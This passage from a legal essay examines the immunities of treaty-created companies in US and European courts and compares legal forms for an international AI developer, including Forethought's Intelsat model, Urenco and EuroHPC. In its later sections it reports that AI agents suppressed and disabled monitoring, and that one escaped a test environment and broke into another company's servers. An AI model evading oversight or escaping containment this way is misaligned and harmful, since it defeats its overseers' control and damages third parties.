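That prediction was too strong. In *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022), the same appeal court allowed a claim by Cuban doctors who had worked in Brazil. They alleged that the organisation had profited from forced labour by passing Brazil's payments to Cuba through a bank account in Washington and keeping a fee. The alleged wrong included handling the money, which happened in the United States, whereas the IFC's payments were wrongful only because of what happened in India.

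### Why commercial activity decides most American cases

A treaty company could seek immunity in the United States in two main ways, and both lead to the 1976 Act.

The US President could designate a company created by treaty as entitled to immunity under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, but this is unlikely if the United States is not a member. Congress recorded in 1988 that the State Department did not consider it customary to grant immunity to organizations the United States had not joined, although a few have received it.

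The company could also claim to be an "agency or instrumentality" of the foreign states that own it. One way to qualify is for a foreign state to own a majority of its shares, but in many treaty companies no single state does. Some American courts have let several states add their shares together, as in a case about a shipping company wholly owned by six governments. Case refused to do this for the Arab Monetary Fund because it would have made much of the 1945 Act pointless. He also noted that if the Fund was an instrumentality of its members, it might be an instrumentality of Iraq and fall under the sanctions.

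Eurofima's ownership would be a further problem, because many of its shares belong to railway companies rather than governments. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that a state must own the majority of the shares itself, so shares held by a separate state-owned company do not count.

If neither route works, the company is an ordinary foreign company and has no immunity. If either works, it has the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover commercial activity with a sufficient American connection. Under the 1976 Act, whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. Buying computers is commercial even when they are for a public research programme, so the public aim that leads states to found a treaty company does not give it immunity for its ordinary contracts.

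A group of international lawyers told the Supreme Court in *Jam* that this test makes no sense for international organisations, which have no sovereign acts to distinguish from their commercial ones. The objection has some force for a body like the UN, but it is weak for a treaty company, since states choose the company form because the work calls for ordinary management and trade.

In *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025), a dispute over a satellite contract with an Indian state-owned company, the Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act does not require claimants to show separately that the defendant has "minimum contacts" with the United States. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires this.

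### The European condition of a reasonable alternative

European courts also ask whether the claimant has another way to pursue the claim, because immunity restricts the right of access to a court guaranteed by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The European Court of Human Rights set out the test in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British men employed by outside firms worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When their work ended, they argued that German law on temporary labour had made them employees of the Agency. The German courts dismissed their claims because the Agency had immunity. The European Court found no violation, but it said that whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights was a "material factor". They could have gone to the Agency's appeals board, and they might have claimed damages from the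 firms.

National courts have sometimes applied this test strictly. In 2009 Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld a ruling that denied the Western European Union, a defence organisation, immunity in a dispute with an employee. The organisation had an internal appeals body, but member governments appointed its members for short terms and its procedure did not guarantee public hearings. A treaty company that wants to keep its immunity in Europe should therefore make sure its own tribunal is independent.

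The test is not absolute. In a 2013 case over the Srebrenica massacre, the European Court accepted the UN's immunity even though the victims' relatives had no other way to seek a remedy. It gave great weight to the fact that the claim concerned military operations under the Security Council's authority. In *J.C. and Others v. Belgium* (2021), it upheld the Holy See's immunity as a foreign state and confirmed that such immunity does not depend on an alternative remedy. A company that sells goods would hardly be comparable to either body.

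In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a related dispute between SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, and a fuel supplier. The supplier claimed that SHAPE owed it money for deliveries to Afghanistan and had money in a Belgian account frozen. SHAPE asked a Dutch court to release the money. The Court of Justice held that SHAPE's claim to immunity did not automatically take the case outside the EU's rules on civil and commercial jurisdiction, and that the military use of the fuel did not make the contract an exercise of public power. This reasoning is close to the American focus on the nature of a transaction, although the court was deciding which rules of jurisdiction applied, not whether SHAPE was immune.

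The American and European tests can produce opposite results. An American court may hear a supplier's claim over a commercial contract even if the contract provides another remedy, although it would normally enforce an arbitration clause. A European court may uphold immunity from a claim over the same contract if arbitration is available. The villagers in *Jam* would have had a better chance under the European test, because their lack of any other court would have counted against immunity.

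### Who can protect the company abroad

A treaty company may also need protection from a third state, for example if that state confiscates its warehouse and the local courts refuse to help. An ordinary company can ask its home state to take up the claim through diplomatic protection. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that the right to bring such a claim normally belongs to the company's state, not to the states of its shareholders. Belgium therefore could not claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company for the company's losses in Spain.

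A treaty company formed under one member's law has that state's nationality, so the Moselle company could have turned to Germany. But a company that its founders have cut loose from all national law resembles a stateless person, as Seidl-Hohenveldern points out. He considers three possible protectors:

- The host state could act, because its law fills the gaps in the company's statutes. He objects that this would go against the wishes of founders who wanted no national ties.
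- An international organisation that sponsored the company could act for it. He objects that the founders and the organisation had meant to separate the two.
- The owner states could act by looking through the company to its shareholders. Each could claim for its own share, and all of them together could claim for the whole.

He prefers joint action by the owners, since they would not want to leave their enterprise unprotected. But the owners may disagree. If the warehouse was worth 90 million francs and a state with 20 per cent of the shares did not want to offend the confiscating government, the others could claim only 72 million between them. The confiscating government could also cite *Barcelona Traction* against any claim by shareholders.

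Protection by the host state is the better solution. Seidl-Hohenveldern's objection rests only on what the founders want, so they can remove it by stating in the treaty that the host state will protect the company. But the treaty would not oblige a third state to accept the host state's claim on the company's behalf. Incorporating the company under the host state's law would make that protection more secure, because it would give the company a nationality that other states already recognise. The founders could still exclude most of that state's company law.

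A company with recognised international personality might also bring a claim in its own name, as the UN can. The BIS did something similar when it negotiated with three governments over looted gold. But the other state would have to accept the company's status, and a government that has just confiscated the company's warehouse has little reason to do so.

### One unpaid supplier in three countries

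Suppose a supplier delivers $2 million worth of pumps to a treaty company, which fails to pay. The company has its seat in state A and is registered under A's law. State B is also a member of the treaty, but state C is not. The company has a bank account in each of the three countries. The treaty allows lawsuits against the company only in A, and protects its property in member states from seizure until a court has given final judgment. The Arab Monetary Fund's articles contain broadly similar clauses.

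| | Host state A | Member state B | Third state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist in law? | Yes, under A's own law | Yes, under the treaty | Probably, as a foreign company |
| Can the supplier sue? | Yes | No | Yes, if C's courts have jurisdiction and C's law grants no immunity |
| Can it freeze the account first? | No | No | Perhaps, under C's law |
| Can it collect after winning in A? | Yes | Yes, if B enforces A's judgments | Yes, if C enforces A's judgments and grants no immunity |

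In A, the supplier has a straightforward claim for the price. It cannot freeze the account during the case, but it can collect from the account after a final judgment.

In B, the court must dismiss the claim because B has accepted the treaty. If B is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the supplier could complain that it has lost access to a court. The complaint would probably fail, since the courts of A offer a reasonable alternative, but it would be much stronger if the treaty barred lawsuits everywhere and provided no arbitration.

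The treaty's restriction on lawsuits does not bind the court in C. If C is the United States and the company does not qualify for immunity, the supplier can sue it like any other foreign company, provided the dispute has enough connection with the country. If the company does qualify, the supplier can still sue because buying pumps is commercial, but it would have to show a link such as a duty to pay in New York, which the Supreme Court accepted as sufficient in a 1992 case about Argentine bonds. Immunity would help protect the bank account, because the 1976 Act generally forbids freezing a foreign state's property before judgment unless the state has explicitly agreed.

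The supplier may therefore have a better chance in C, which has no part in the company, than in B, which owns some of it. The company cannot change this through its treaty, but it can put an arbitration clause in the supply contract. That clause would bind the supplier because the supplier agreed to it, and most countries would enforce it.

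## Legal forms open to an international AI developer

Since 2023 researchers have published several plans for states to develop advanced AI together. In the main plans, they propose an intergovernmental organisation or an EU body, or leave the legal form to the founders. None of these plans includes a treaty company. Founders could also copy Urenco, a uranium company that three governments closely control but that has no general legal privileges. Urenco's form seems best for sensitive technology, and an EU body is the quickest to set up. A treaty company is worth the extra effort mainly when its owners do not trust the host state's future laws.

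### What researchers have proposed

#### A single permitted developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes reducing the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival by creating the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits equitably and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development.

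The members of a consortium can work through a contract, a company or an international organisation, so the word "consortium" does not settle the legal form. Only governments can ban the laboratory's competitors, so the states would need a treaty for the moratorium even if a company ran the laboratory.

#### An organisation modelled on Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, takes its model from satellite communications. It starts from the view that people will use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commercial purposes. The usual comparisons are with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but neither had a commercial purpose.

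In Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation owned the satellites, and COMSAT, a private American company set up under a 1962 law, managed them. Telecommunications carriers held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the other half. The US President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Intelsat's member countries invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and access to the technology.

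Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

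In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. The definitive agreements of 1973 ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition period and capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model in a draft treaty for "a new intergovernmental organisation". The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Forethought tentatively favours this form because it could slow the race to build AGI and stop any one country from controlling the result, on terms the United States might accept.

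The United States would hold 52 per cent of the organisation's shares, and the other founders would hold a combined 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that comply with the limits on training. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

An international organisation that issues shares and makes profits resembles the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). But the draft has no clauses on the organisation's seat, legal personality, immunities, taxes or debts. Leaving out debts is risky for the founders, as the Westland case showed.

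The draft treaty's voting rules could also let the United States make major decisions alone. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a condition that would prevent this, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits it.

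#### A European laboratory

The European debate is about what legal form a "CERN for AI" would take. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution to research and build trustworthy AI. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

Despite the name, the think tank rejects CERN's legal form because an intergovernmental organisation takes too long to found. It prefers a joint undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can create by regulation. A joint undertaking can accept public and private money, sell what it develops and admit some countries from outside the EU.

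The think tank relied on a legal comparison by The Good Lobby, a non-profit. The comparison covered CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, European research infrastructure consortia and the Belgian research centre imec. It included no treaty company and nothing like Urenco, so it is not evidence against either.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a centre founded by treaty, the form that the think tank rejects. In a viewpoint for Science|Business, they accuse the European Commission of using CERN's name for plans that bear little resemblance to CERN. They argue that CERN's treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* traces their plan for a publicly governed centre to a CAIRNE report of December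 2025.

The best argument for an intergovernmental laboratory is stable funding. According to the Centre for Future Generations, CERN's members commit for at least seven years, whereas a member of EuroHPC can leave on six months' notice. The main objection is that a laboratory like CERN exists for research, while an AI developer also has to sell products and compete for staff.

#### A partnership with no fixed form

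*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for joint development by "bridge powers", countries with AI expertise that are too small to keep up with the leading developers alone. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 1,079,000 for the United States. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so it makes sense to share the cost.

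The blueprint cites CERN, Airbus, the fusion project ITER and Intelsat as precedents. These have different legal forms (CERN is an intergovernmental organisation and Airbus is a company), and the blueprint leaves the choice of form to the founding members. It does call for government oversight combined with freedom for the managers to act quickly, an arrangement Urenco has worked under for more than fifty years.

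### Urenco: an ordinary company under a committee of governments

The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for power stations. Centrifuges can also enrich it for bombs, so the governments wanted to create a commercial business while keeping control of the technology.

The treaty appears in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Article I commits the three states to promote "joint industrial enterprises", in which each state, or a commercial firm it nominates, may take an equal share. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, the main company is an English private limited company incorporated on 31 August 1971. In 2022, the utilities E.ON and RWE each indirectly owned half of its German holding company.

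None of the treaty's seventeen articles gives Urenco legal personality, immunity from suit, immunity from seizure or a tax exemption. Urenco became a legal person by registering like any other English company, and English company law limits its owners' liability. A bank can sue it and seize its assets. The treaty does not contain Urenco's statutes either. Urenco is therefore even closer to an ordinary company than the International Moselle Company, whose treaty fixed both its statutes and its tax exemptions.

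#### What the governments control

The treaty set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. Every decision must be unanimous. Under Article II, the committee decides on:

- transfers of information, licences and exports of equipment or materials to places outside the three countries;
- the founding documents and composition of the enterprises, and any change to them;
- the sites of major installations;
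- safeguards against military use, and questions of secrecy;
- research programmes that the governments fund jointly.

The committee can issue directives on these matters at any time, and the enterprises must carry them out. It also approved the main financial terms of the contracts between the enterprises while they were building their first plants.

Any one government could therefore stop a foreign investor from becoming a partner. But "composition" may not cover a sale of shares in a holding company above the enterprise, such as the German one. Founders who copy this clause should mention indirect owners.

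Article III prevents the governments from competing with their own company. They may not exploit centrifuge enrichment commercially outside the partnership or help anyone else do so. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint enterprises and give them four months to accept. In return, the enterprises must try to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries. If they lack the money for new capacity, they must still fill the order if the customer's side agrees to provide the missing money.

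The duty to fill orders would be valuable to members of an AI project that fear losing access to the best models. The ban on competition would be less useful, because Article III binds governments and does not mention firms that act without government help. Private companies lead AI development, so the states would also have to pass national laws to restrict these companies.

#### Growth and theft

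When Urenco's technology spread to new countries, the governments made new treaties. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, reports that they signed one with the United States in 1992 for an enrichment plant there. In 2005 they signed the Treaty of Cardiff with France because the French company Areva intended to use the centrifuges, according to the treaty text published by the UK Government. Urenco and Areva each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company, the joint venture that makes the centrifuges, according to a later treaty in the UK Government's series. Making a new treaty each time is slow, but it kept the original governments in control as the business grew.

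Any government may leave the Treaty of Almelo on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years. The rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards continue to apply after a government leaves, until the parties agree on a replacement.

These controls did not prevent theft. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Bannink, of the Laka Foundation, discusses Khan's network in a history of Urenco. The committee could refuse a licence, but that could not stop someone from copying the drawings. A developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are easier to copy than a centrifuge, so good security would matter more than the legal form.

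### EuroHPC: a body created by EU regulation

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers and supports "AI factories", which give researchers and firms computing power and help with AI. It does not develop AI itself. Its founding regulation of 2021 replaced one from 2018 and runs until the end of 2033. The regulation names the EU, 29 European countries and two industry associations as members, and lets four more countries take part if they join certain EU programmes.

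#### Personality, immunities and debts

Each EU country must give EuroHPC the widest legal capacity that that country's law gives any legal person. EuroHPC therefore did not need a charter or an entry in a company register. Its seat is in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg law applies to matters that EU law does not cover.

The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities applies to EuroHPC and its staff. The protocol exempts EuroHPC from direct taxes and bars creditors from seizing its property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. EuroHPC has no general immunity from suit. The Court of Justice hears staff disputes, claims for damage caused by staff at work, and contract disputes if the contract provides for it.

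Under Article 23 of the regulation, EuroHPC is "solely responsible for meeting its obligations". An unpaid supplier would therefore find it hard to claim from the member states. However, a country that leaves is still bound by obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the country gave notice. EuroHPC is also not liable for damage caused by how a host organisation runs one of its machines.

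#### Voting and staff

The EU has half the votes on the governing board and must cast them as a block. Under the 2021 rules, the other votes depend on the subject:

| Subject | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| General administration | The EU and at least half of the participating states' votes |
| Most decisions on research and on choosing hosts | The EU and 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, with 65 per cent of their population |
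| Buying and running a particular supercomputer | 75 per cent of all votes, with the states' votes weighted by what they contribute to the machine |

No decision can pass without the EU's agreement. A single country can block decisions only on a machine for which it provides more than half of the states' contributions. The industry associations attend board meetings but have no vote.

Article 20 of EuroHPC's regulation places its staff under the EU's civil service rules, so its managers cannot drop those rules. The Centre for Future Generations nevertheless argues that joint undertakings can offer competitive salaries and that EuroHPC chose its restrictive conditions voluntarily. A new AI body would need different terms in its own regulation. In 2023 EuroHPC recruited only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36, and it blamed the staff shortage partly on the difficulty of finding specialists.

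#### The gigafactory amendment

In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) extended EuroHPC's task to AI gigafactories, sites large enough to develop and run very large AI models. Under the regulation, a consortium builds and operates each gigafactory, and its members can work together under a contract or form a new company.

The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays the rest, plus all the running costs. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could pay €680 million. If the states paid the same, the consortium would pay the remaining €2.64 billion. EuroHPC would own 17 per cent of the equipment for at least five years, and the EU would receive 17 per cent of the computing time. The EU can also buy computing time in advance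 instead of owning equipment.

Private partners may therefore provide most of the money, but they do not get full control. The organisation that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and EU-based owners. A committee of the Commission and the states that contribute must approve certain decisions in advance:

- agreements that give non-EU users access, if they raise security concerns;
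- changes in ultimate ownership or control, and major financial restructuring;
- moves of critical assets out of the EU;
- significant changes in the gigafactory's purpose.

This resembles Urenco's Joint Committee, but the regulation otherwise leaves management to the consortium and gives its committee no general power to issue directives. The committee's powers also cover the facility rather than the models customers train there. If a European firm trained a model in a gigafactory and sold the weights abroad, nothing in this list would require the committee's approval.

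### How the two compare with a treaty company

#### Speed of founding

The best case for a joint undertaking is speed. The Centre for Future Generations notes that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the proposal for it. But treaty bodies have not always been slow:

| Body | Period | Months |
|---|---|---:|
| International Moselle Company | Signature to entry into force of the treaty | 2 |
| BIS | Signature of the treaty to opening | 4 |
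| EuroHPC | Proposal to operation | 10 |
| Urenco | Signature of the treaty to incorporation | 18 |
| Eurochemic | Signature to entry into force of the treaty | 19 |
| Intelsat | US law to interim agreements | 24 |

EuroHPC's record is better than the table suggests, because its ten months include negotiation and most of the other periods do not. Urenco took 33 months counting from the declaration of principles that its founders drew up in November 1968, a date given by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

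The EU could set up EuroHPC quickly because its treaties already allowed such bodies, so no national parliament had to ratify a new treaty. EuroHPC's rules can be amended quickly for the same reason. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), the Council received the Commission's proposal on gigafactories on 15 July 2025. The amendment was in force six months later. Every government supported it, but a qualified majority would have been enough, according to the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

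The main objection to this route is that the EU controls it. Switzerland can join EuroHPC, but it has no vote in the Council, which can rewrite the regulation. The Centre for Future Generations wants countries such as the United Kingdom and Canada to be equal partners, which would be hard in a body where the EU holds half the votes. The form would not suit the American-led project that Forethought describes either.

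#### Control of sensitive technology

The best reason to copy Almelo is that it gives governments the tightest control of the three forms. Each partner has a veto over exports, however large the business becomes. Founders could add a similar committee to a treaty company, as Eurochemic's founders did, but Eurochemic's committee decided many matters by a three-quarters majority, so a country could be outvoted.

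EuroHPC is less suited to secret work. Its supercomputers are mainly for civilian use, and the EU law on public access to documents applies to it. The regulation protects sensitive information, but a body that had to keep model weights secret from foreign intelligence services would probably need stricter rules.

If an AI company needed a committee's unanimous approval for each new market, one government could hold up the whole business over an unrelated dispute. Urenco sells a physical product to a limited number of customers, whereas an AI developer might sell access to its models to millions of people in a hundred countries. The committee would therefore have to approve ordinary sales in advance by category, and decide individually only on the most sensitive transfers, such as those of model weights.

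#### Access to private capital

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, so private money could matter a great deal. Urenco's form makes private money easy to bring in, because investors and lenders already understand an English limited company and the treaty expressly allows private owners, subject to the governments' approval.

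EuroHPC has no shares to sell because its members contribute to programmes and machines instead. The gigafactory rules let private investors put money into the consortium instead of EuroHPC itself. Public funding remains small for the purpose. The EU's basic contribution to EuroHPC is limited to about €4.1 billion for all its activities, a sixth of what the Centre for Future Generations wants for data centres alone.

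A treaty company can also have private shareholders, but they depend on terms that governments have written. After the forced buy-out at the BIS, new investors would probably want a clear right to sell their shares and a formula for the price before they put in money.

#### Exposure to national law

Urenco's treaty hardly protects it from its host states. If the United Kingdom doubled its tax on company profits, Urenco would have to pay the higher rate, and the treaty's articles would give the Dutch and German governments no grounds to object.

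They would have a better case if the United Kingdom nationalised a partner's shares, because changes in composition need the committee's approval. But English courts enforce treaties only if Parliament has made them part of domestic law, so the other governments would have to settle the matter with the British government. Under Article VIII, any government can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds, and the United Kingdom could do so in its own case.

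EuroHPC is much safer in this respect. EU regulations apply directly in every member country and take precedence over national law, so Luxembourg cannot change EuroHPC's status alone.

The strongest argument for a treaty company is that it can give similar protection to states outside the EU. Eurofima's statutes override Swiss law, and the BIS can take Switzerland before an international tribunal. This protection would matter most if the state hosting the company were also far more powerful than its partners. In Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the project's data centres, so its partners would have good reason to want a clause that later American laws could not override.

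The main objection to a treaty company is that founders may not need most of what it offers. Urenco has run a sensitive international business without tax exemptions or immunities, and every privilege gives parliaments another reason to delay ratification. The law also offers limited protection against a host government that breaks the treaty and seizes the data centres. Forethought therefore adds technical safeguards. The leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down, and the project would split the encrypted model weights so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

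## A treaty charter for an AI developer, clause by clause

Suppose that twelve states, including Switzerland but not the United States, create a company by treaty to train advanced AI models and sell access to them worldwide. No such company exists, but the one in this example has its seat in Geneva and one data centre each in Switzerland and another member state. It also rents computers from a cloud provider in the United States. Governments hold 90 per cent of the shares, and private investors hold the rest and receive dividends.

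A charter could protect this company well from Swiss company law and from seizure in the member states, but it could do little about lawsuits and AI laws in countries outside the treaty, where many of the company's customers would be. If the company shared profits with private investors, it would also lose most of the benefit of a tax exemption.

### Company law: what has to replace the Swiss rules

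The founders could copy Eurofima's override clause, which keeps its statutes valid despite contrary Swiss law. The clause displaces a Swiss rule only where the statutes contain a conflicting one, so the founders would have to write a rule for each subject they don't want Swiss law to govern.

#### Directors' duties

Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, directors must safeguard the company's interests. If they breach their duties, they are liable for the losses this causes the company, its shareholders and its creditors. This could make caution risky for them. If they held back a finished model for six months after it failed a safety test, and the company lost €400 million in sales, an investor might argue that they had neglected the company's interests.

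The charter should therefore state that the safety mandate comes before profit. It should also keep directors personally liable if they ignore the mandate. Shareholders are unlikely to sue over an unsafe release that made them money, so the charter should give an independent inspector the right to sue as well.

#### Minority rights

Swiss law lets any shareholder challenge an unlawful resolution in court. Shareholders with at least 10 per cent of the capital can also ask a court to dissolve the company for good cause. The private investors hold exactly 10 per cent, so together they could ask a Swiss court to dissolve a company founded by twelve governments.

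The Moselle states excluded dissolution by a court, and these founders should do the same. The investors then need another way to exit, such as a right to sell their shares back at a price set by a formula. Challenges to resolutions could go to an arbitral tribunal, as they do at the BIS.

#### Insolvency

The board of an over-indebted Swiss company must normally notify the court, which can declare the company bankrupt. Its assets are then sold to pay the creditors. An AI developer's most valuable asset would probably be its model weights, and the highest bidder might be someone the member states consider dangerous.

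Suppose the company owes €6 billion. Its chips and buildings sell for €2 billion, and a bidder offers €3 billion for the weights. In an ordinary sale the creditors would lose €1 billion. If the charter let the member states keep the weights without paying, the creditors would lose €4 billion, and lenders would charge for that risk from the start. A fairer clause would let the states block the sale only if they paid what the bidder had offered.

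The charter should also limit the owners' liability for all other debts. If the founders excluded Swiss insolvency law without replacing it, they would risk a claim like Westland's.

### Changing the safety mandate

If the treaty listed the dangers the company must test for, and all twelve governments had to agree to any change, the list would soon be out of date. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Founders who drafted their list a few years earlier might have included biological weapons and cyberattacks but not agents disabling monitoring.

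If each of the twelve governments had a 90 per cent chance of approving a change within a year, and they decided independently, the chance of all twelve approving would be 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. The chance of at least nine approving, enough for a three-quarters majority, would be about 97 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but requiring unanimity would be a serious obstacle even among governments that usually agree.

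Ratification takes time too. The Moselle states needed 26 months to bring their last protocol into force. Eurofima's shareholders changed twelve articles of its statutes in about four months, because governments that did not object counted as agreeing. The founders could use both procedures and add a faster one for emergencies:

| Rule | Who can change it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comes before profit | All twelve governments, by a ratified amendment | Two years or more |
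| List of dangers and test thresholds | The board, unless four governments object within three months | Four months |
| Temporary limits on a particular model | A safety committee | Days |

The temporary limits should lapse after 90 days unless nine governments confirm them. Otherwise a few governments with AI companies of their own could use the committee to hold back a competitor. However, a justified limit would also lapse if four governments refused to confirm it.

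It would also help if the charter required a yearly review of its list of dangers, with recommended updates. California's AI safety law, copied in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a state department to do this for the law's main definitions from 2027.

### Protecting weights, chips and rented computers from seizure

The BIS's charter protects its property from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation. Those terms protect gold better than model weights, because a government can copy weights without taking them from the company. If police copied a disk during a search, a court might find that they had seized nothing. An AI developer's charter should therefore also prohibit governments from copying the weights or forcing employees to reveal them.

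The table shows how far a well-drafted clause would reach.

| Asset | In a member state | In a state outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protected, if the clause covers copying | Local law only |
| Chips the company owns | Protected | Local law only |
| Chips it leases or has bought on credit | Protected from governments, but the lender should be able to recover them | Local law only |
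| Rented cloud capacity | Protected, if the clause covers orders to the provider | Local law only |

Rented computing capacity is the hardest to protect. The company owns neither the building nor the machines, so a clause about its property would not stop a government from ordering the provider to cut off service. The 1936 protocol that governments signed for the BIS covers property that another institution holds for it. A similar clause would protect weights stored on a provider's machines, but it would not guarantee that the machines kept running.

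The treaty would have no force in the United States, so the company's only real protection there would be never to keep a complete, unencrypted copy of its best model on rented American machines.

Too much immunity would also make chips harder to finance. Eurofima can take back a train if a railway stops paying, and a lender that had paid for €1 billion of chips would want the same right. The charter should therefore protect the company's property from governments but let creditors enforce final judgments and security agreements. Creditors should not be able to seize model weights, and the member states should pay compensation instead, as in an insolvency. The charter should also let inspectors enter the company's premises. Eurochemic's plant was inviolable, but officials could still enter to enforce health and safety rules.

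### Immunity from suit: two American cases

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which an AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) that the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims yet. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

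California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits and restore money that people lost. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but a million misled customers would come to $2.5 billion.

If the treaty company had caused the same incident from its Geneva data centre, Swiss immunity would not protect it in California. It might not qualify for immunity under American law, since no single state owns most of its shares. Even if it did, the immunity would not cover commercial activity, such as training and selling AI models, that has a sufficient connection to the United States.

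The deception claim would have that connection if the company had made its promises to customers in California. The unsafe-testing claim is less certain. The company could cite the later ruling in *Jam* and argue that the core of the case was what its engineers did in Geneva. California could answer that the break-in harmed an American company. American law also removes immunity for commercial acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States, so California would probably win this argument.

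The result would change if the United States joined the treaty and gave the company full immunity. California could then neither sue the company nor enforce a subpoena against it. According to Smalley, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company with inviolable archives would not have to hand over any documents.

#### The Anthropic copyright settlement

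Authors sued Anthropic for using pirated books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on legally bought books but not on illegal copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (Associated Press, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). At that price, the settlement covers roughly 500,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, but several people have appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

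Authors might find it much harder to sue the treaty company. Copyright is territorial, so if the company had copied their books only in Geneva, they would generally have to rely on Swiss law and would naturally sue in Switzerland. If the charter followed the BIS's 1987 headquarters agreement, they would lose, because the agreement's exceptions to immunity do not cover copyright. The authors could then have no court to hear their claim, like the villagers in *Jam*.

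Article 28 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) guards against this. When the government concludes a headquarters agreement, it must ensure that the organisation adopts suitable ways of settling private disputes, including those that do not arise from a contract. But if the founding treaty granted immunity directly, there might be no headquarters agreement to trigger that duty, so the founders should write the safeguard into the treaty.

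#### What the company should give in return

The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The same principle is a good basis for any immunity the treaty company receives. What it should offer depends on who is making the claim:

| Claimant | What the charter should provide |
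|---|---|
| Customers and suppliers | Arbitration, under a clause in their contracts |
| Employees | A tribunal with independent judges |
| People and companies the AI has harmed | A waiver of immunity in the courts where the harm occurred, backed by compulsory insurance |
| Copyright owners | A waiver of immunity for damages |
| Public authorities | An independent inspector who can demand documents and stop a test |

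Arbitration works only for people who have agreed to it. Neither Hugging Face nor the authors had a contract accepting the risk of a break-in. Boone reports that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused to children and adults. Parents suing over an injured child would also need a court and the right to enforce its judgment.

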